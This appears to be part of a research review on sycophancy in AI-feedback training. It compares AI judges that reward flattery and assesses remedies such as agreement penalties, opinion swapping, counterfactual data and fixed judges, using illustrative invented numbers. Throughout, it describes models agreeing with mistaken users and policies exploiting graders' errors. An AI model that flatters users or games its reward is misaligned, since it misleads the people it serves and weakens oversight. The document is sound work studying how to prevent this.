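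An older remedy is to add new training examples. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) generated prompts in which a user gives an opinion on a claim with a known answer. The target response depended only on the facts, and the user's opinion was unrelated to them, so a model could not do well by agreeing. A short round of fine-tuning on this data made Google's PaLM models less likely to follow a user's opinion. The study measured how models answer users, so it leaves open whether the same data would change how they judge.

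Later results suggest that the training method matters. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on political leanings, supervised fine-tuning on balanced examples removed a leaning that training on balanced preference pairs had barely changed. If the same is true of flattery, a developer would do better to add synthetic disagreement as example answers than as preference pairs.

### A judge with a different history

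Bai and colleagues showed that a model straight from pretraining can produce usable harmlessness labels, but they did not measure whether it rewarded flattery less than a tuned judge did. Such a model may still favour agreement, as the pretrained models did in the opinion test. Recent pretraining text may also include conversations with chatbots that had already learned to please users.

Choosing a tuned judge from another developer offers limited protection. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three evaluators, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all of them favoured the flattering version far more often than people did, so replacing one with another would have changed little.

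Using several judges has the same weakness. Suppose that judge i has an agreement gap of

Gᵢ = u + vᵢ

where u is the part that all the judges share and vᵢ is particular to one of them. Averaging the scores of many judges shrinks the v terms towards their own average, but it leaves u untouched. If every developer hires similar raters, gives them similar instructions or uses the same public datasets, then u could include a preference for flattery.

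Fein and colleagues found signs of this kind of overlap in writing style. They measured whether a reward model's scores rose or fell as answers became more typical of one language model than of others. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but every reward model they tested had some of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Answers from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families are common in widely used preference datasets, which could explain why reward models from different developers respond to their styles. Fein and colleagues did not trace the effect to particular data, and a reward model that favors a familiar style does not necessarily favor flattery.

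Judges can still differ. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) had three open models rank answers under the same written principles. Sycophancy counted in an answer's favour for Google's Gemma 3 12B, made almost no difference for Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, and counted against an answer for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Each model ranked its own answers, so the answers differed as well as the judges, but the results suggest that a developer should measure a candidate judge's agreement gap rather than infer it from the company that made the judge.

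### Hiding or swapping the user's opinion

A judge cannot reward agreement with an opinion it never sees, so a developer could delete the opinion from the judge's prompt. A variant keeps the opinion but has the judge score each answer twice, once with the user in favour of a claim and once with the user against it. Let u now be +1 or −1 for the user's side and a be +1 or −1 for the answer's side. If t is the judge's taste for agreement and q(y) is everything else it values, its score is

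s(y, u) = q(y) + t·a·u.

Averaging the two scores gives q(y), which doesn't depend on the user's side. Half the difference between them is t·a, which measures the judge's bias.

Praise that takes no side, such as calling a question insightful, is part of q(y), so averaging does not remove it. An answer that begins "You're right to be sceptical" reveals the deleted opinion. If the opinion is swapped, that opening makes no sense, and the answer may lose points for reasons unrelated to flattery. Some opinions cannot be removed without removing the task. If the judge cannot see that the user with influenza plans to ask for antibiotics, the sentence correcting her looks like a digression.

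The developer would have to hide more than the latest message from the judge. Many assistants receive a short profile of the user, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect on 14 models. Placing a matching profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The models were answering users, but a judge that reads the same profile might be influenced too.

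Gaebler and colleagues used a related comparison with AI judges. To score an answer for sycophancy, the judge also received fresh answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion and assessed whether the substance had changed. This avoids penalising agreement that the model would have expressed anyway, and nobody needs to know whether the user is right. But if a model's answer is that antibiotics cure influenza, with or without the user's opinion, the comparison will not flag the error.

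### Principles that reward correction

The same experiment shows why written principles may not be enough. Gaebler and colleagues turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, of which they used 89. Each of the three models scored its own answers on every criterion and separately ranked them under the constitution's guidance. The researchers then fitted weights wᵢ so that the total

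r(y) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ(y)

reproduced the rankings as closely as possible, where xᵢ(y) is the answer's score on criterion i. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive. Gemma had received the right instruction, and its rankings still favoured the behaviour.

Because the weight was explicit, the researchers could change it. They set increasingly large penalties on sycophancy, selected the highest-scoring answer to each prompt from a fixed set, and fine-tuned each model on the selected answers. They then asked each model to rate the same text out of 5, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The difference between the two ratings shrank in all three models as the penalty grew. It also shrank for written arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions.

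Some difference remained even under strong penalties. Gaebler and colleagues attribute part of it to grading errors, because a large penalty can favour the more sycophantic of two answers if the grader mistakenly scores it as less sycophantic. Averaging several gradings would reduce these errors. Selecting from a fixed set of answers is also mild optimisation, whereas a policy trained with reinforcement learning could find kinds of flattery that the grader consistently misses.

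This is the most direct test of a repair to AI feedback, because AI judges supplied both the scores and the rankings. The repair changed a numerical weight and achieved a clear reduction. Changing only the judge's instructions had a smaller effect in the rubric experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, where rubrics that suppressed a risky value lowered inappropriate agreement by about 1 point compared with a neutral rubric.

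A developer can also limit what a reward learns from biased labels. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels for job recommendations to increasingly favour gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the policy, but rewards built from the criteria passed on very little of it. The relevant criterion recorded whether a model treated men and women differently but not which group benefited, so a weight on it could not specifically reward the stereotype. A sycophancy criterion lacks this protection, because a positive weight on it rewards flattery directly. For such cases, the researchers also fitted a version that did not allow positive weights on undesirable behaviours, with similar results.

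### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues correct the reward itself. For prompts in which the user is mistaken, they subtract an amount λ from the reward of every answer that agrees. Let M₁ be the average of exp(ηr) over the original policy's agreeing answers and M₀ the average over its corrections. By the reweighting formula, training then gives

new odds of agreement = old odds × exp(−ηλ) · M₁ / M₀.

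They require that training should not make the model agree with mistaken users more often than it did before. The smallest penalty that achieves this makes the new odds equal to the old odds, so

λ = (1/η) ln( M₁ / M₀ ),

or zero if M₁ is no larger than M₀. When every agreeing answer earns one reward and every correction another, λ is simply the agreement gap. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.5 and a strength of 2, a penalty of 0.5 keeps agreement at 40 per cent, whereas training without it raises agreement to 64 per cent.

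The penalty reduces the probability of all agreeing answers by the same factor, so a clear, well-written one keeps its advantage over a poor one. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies meeting their requirement, the policy trained with the penalty is closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced. In that sense, the correction interferes as little as possible with whatever else the model learns from the reward.

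The requirement is modest, because a model that already agrees with mistaken users 40 per cent of the time can meet it without improving. The right penalty depends on the reward and the optimisation strength, so a developer would have to recalculate it for every new judge. Since calculating it for every prompt would be impractical, Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that prevents an increase on average, though agreement could still rise on some questions and fall on others.

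The penalty reduces warranted agreement when the system wrongly classifies a correct user as mistaken, or when a developer applies it to all prompts to avoid deciding which users are correct. Suppose a model trained without the penalty would agree with correct users 80 per cent of the time. At a strength of 2, a penalty of 0.5 on those prompts reduces this to about 60 per cent.

Applying it correctly requires detecting both that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees with them. To detect agreement, Shapira and colleagues suggest an AI judge, a small trained classifier, or a probe that reads the model's internal activations. They warn that any such detector will be noisy and that a policy optimised against it may exploit its errors, for example by endorsing a view by omission. An AI judge trained on approval might also miss gentler forms of flattery.

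They did not train a model with the minimal penalty, but they cite an experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman (2024) subtracted an agreement signal from a reward model's scores and found less sycophancy in the answers selected by best-of-N. None of the studies discussed here reports a comparable test with an AI judge's scores.

### Retraining on flattering losers

Bharadwaj and colleagues repaired reward models with additional comparisons, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They searched Skywork's preference data for pairs in which neither answer showed a particular bias. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected answer to add the bias, for instance by making it more flattering, and the researchers paired it with the original preferred answer, which they still labeled as better. They added ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena and fine-tuned the reward models on the enlarged dataset.

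They did this for five biases: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. On average, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority (miscalibration) fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the difference between how often models and people chose the biased version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

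The new training reduced miscalibration on average but increased it for sycophancy, from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent, and for list formatting, from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the increases overcorrection. The reward models had already chosen flattering answers slightly less often than people did, and the new training widened that difference.

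Whether this counts as a failure depends on the goal. Miscalibration measures distance from human preferences, and a developer who wants to keep human approval of flattery out of the reward may want the reward to diverge from those preferences. The more serious concern is that a reward model could learn to penalize all agreement, because flattery appeared only in the losing answers and the added pairs were built without regard to whether the user was right.

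Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained only the reward models, although the prompted evaluators had the stronger preference for flattery. Developers who use a commercial model as a judge usually cannot retrain it this way.

### When one bias replaces another

A repair can remove the bias it targets and still make the model worse in another respect. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token the model wrote. The penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when they trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes.

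A likely reason is that leaving out expressions of doubt uses fewer tokens and tends to raise the score from reward models.

The experiment did not involve an AI judge or a penalty on flattery, and the rate at which models abandoned answers under pressure did not change significantly. However, Lamparth and colleagues also found a link between flattery and length that could produce a similar substitution. They examined 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posters whom the community had judged at fault. Replies that endorsed the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others.

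A small invented example shows how such a link could matter. Let flattery and length be measured in standard deviations, with a correlation of −0.4 between them, and let the reward be 0.5 times flattery plus 0.5 times length. With light optimisation, the change in each feature is about η times its covariance with the reward. For length this is

0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3.

If the developer removes flattery from the reward, the covariance for length rises to 0.5. Flattery now falls, but answers lengthen faster than before because the reward for flattery had been slowing the increase in length.

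Fein and colleagues found that attempts to correct a bias can also reverse it. Developers had trained several recent reward models on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and these models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer expressed doubt. A reward model that doesn't favour flattery could therefore still score a confident reply that agrees with a mistaken user above a correction that begins "I'm not certain, but".

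Fein and colleagues reduced the biases concerning length, uncertainty and position by removing a direction from each reward model's activations. If h is the activation and p is a direction of length 1 associated with the bias, the repaired activation is

h − (p·h) p.

As described earlier, removing one direction failed for sycophancy. The method relies on the model representing the bias separately from useful information, but agreement with a correct user is useful information.

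Ordinary tests can miss these side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot establish that a repair succeeded, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof changes only the policy that training starts from, while the reward, the repair and the test answers stay the same. With one starting policy the repair succeeds, with another the bias moves elsewhere, and with a third the repair lowers quality without moving the bias.

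They reviewed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a substitution. They recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against the repaired reward, through best-of-N selection or a short training run, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. The theory applies to any numerical reward, including an AI judge's rubric scores, but the experiments used only reward models.

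### Interrupting the succession of judges

Other remedies allow some flattery in each round but are meant to keep it from building up. Restarting each round from a clean model mostly prevented growth in the preference experiments by Roe and colleagues, though in the simple model it fails if sc reaches 1. The starting model's tendency to agree also returns in every round, so a checkpoint saved after supervised fine-tuning may not be clean enough.

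A fixed outside judge keeps the trained policy's flattery from influencing the next set of scores, but under continual training the flattery still grows, only more slowly. Combining a fixed judge with restarted training limits the damage to what one round can do. The judge's quality needs rechecking whenever the starting policy changes, because the result by Lamparth and colleagues implies that a reward that worked well with one policy may fail with the next.

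Adding fact-checked data in each round can counteract the judge. Ordinary ratings are not a substitute, because they could bring back the preference the developer is trying to remove. For example, in the simple model under continual training, with sc = 0.5 and the previous model as judge, the developer could follow each round of reward by training the policy on a mix of its own answers and checked answers that always correct mistaken users. If the policy reproduces the mix exactly and a share m of it is checked, this step multiplies agreement with mistaken users by (1 − m).

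The table shows this agreement after five rounds, in per cent. As before, the numbers are invented.

| Agreement at the start | No checked data | 10 per cent checked | 20 per cent checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 82 | 24 | 3 |
| 75 | 100 | 77 | 30 |

If 10 per cent of the data is checked, a mild preference for agreement reverses, but a preference that starts at 75 per cent rises slowly and settles at 80. Once flattery is well established, the judge restores more flattery in each round than the checked data removes. In this example, much less checked data is needed if it is added early. The checked answers should also include cases in which the user is right, or the policy may learn to contradict everyone.

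The proofs by Zhao and colleagues and by Taori and Hashimoto support the general idea, but they do not cover a judge that changes with the policy. The repeated-training experiments described earlier did not test checked data as a remedy for sycophancy.

### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks don't need an AI judge. A program can compare the final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or run tests on code. If a user suggests a wrong answer and the policy accepts it, the policy loses the reward. Shapira and colleagues regard any reward for agreement here as a fault in the checker, since a correctly specified checker responds only to correctness.

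Training on tasks with checkable answers gives only limited protection against flattery. If a program checks only the final number, the reward is the same whether or not the model also calls the user a genius. If the developer uses a language model to decide whether a free-form answer matches the solution, the training again depends on an AI judge, although this judge has less freedom than one that assesses overall quality. Requests for advice, comments on an essay and most moral questions have no answer key. Training on checkable tasks also does not guarantee less flattery elsewhere. OLMo 3's opinion score, for example, rose during this kind of training.

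A developer may combine checked rewards with an AI judge. Suppose that the judge has an agreement gap of 0.5 on every prompt in which the user is mistaken, and that a checker adds 1 point for a correct answer on 30 per cent of those prompts, which changes the gap on them to −0.5. At a strength of 2, a policy that starts at 40 per cent agreement falls to 20 per cent on the checked prompts and rises to 64 per cent on the rest, which averages to 51 per cent. If the developer measured sycophancy only on questions with known answers, training would appear to have halved it.
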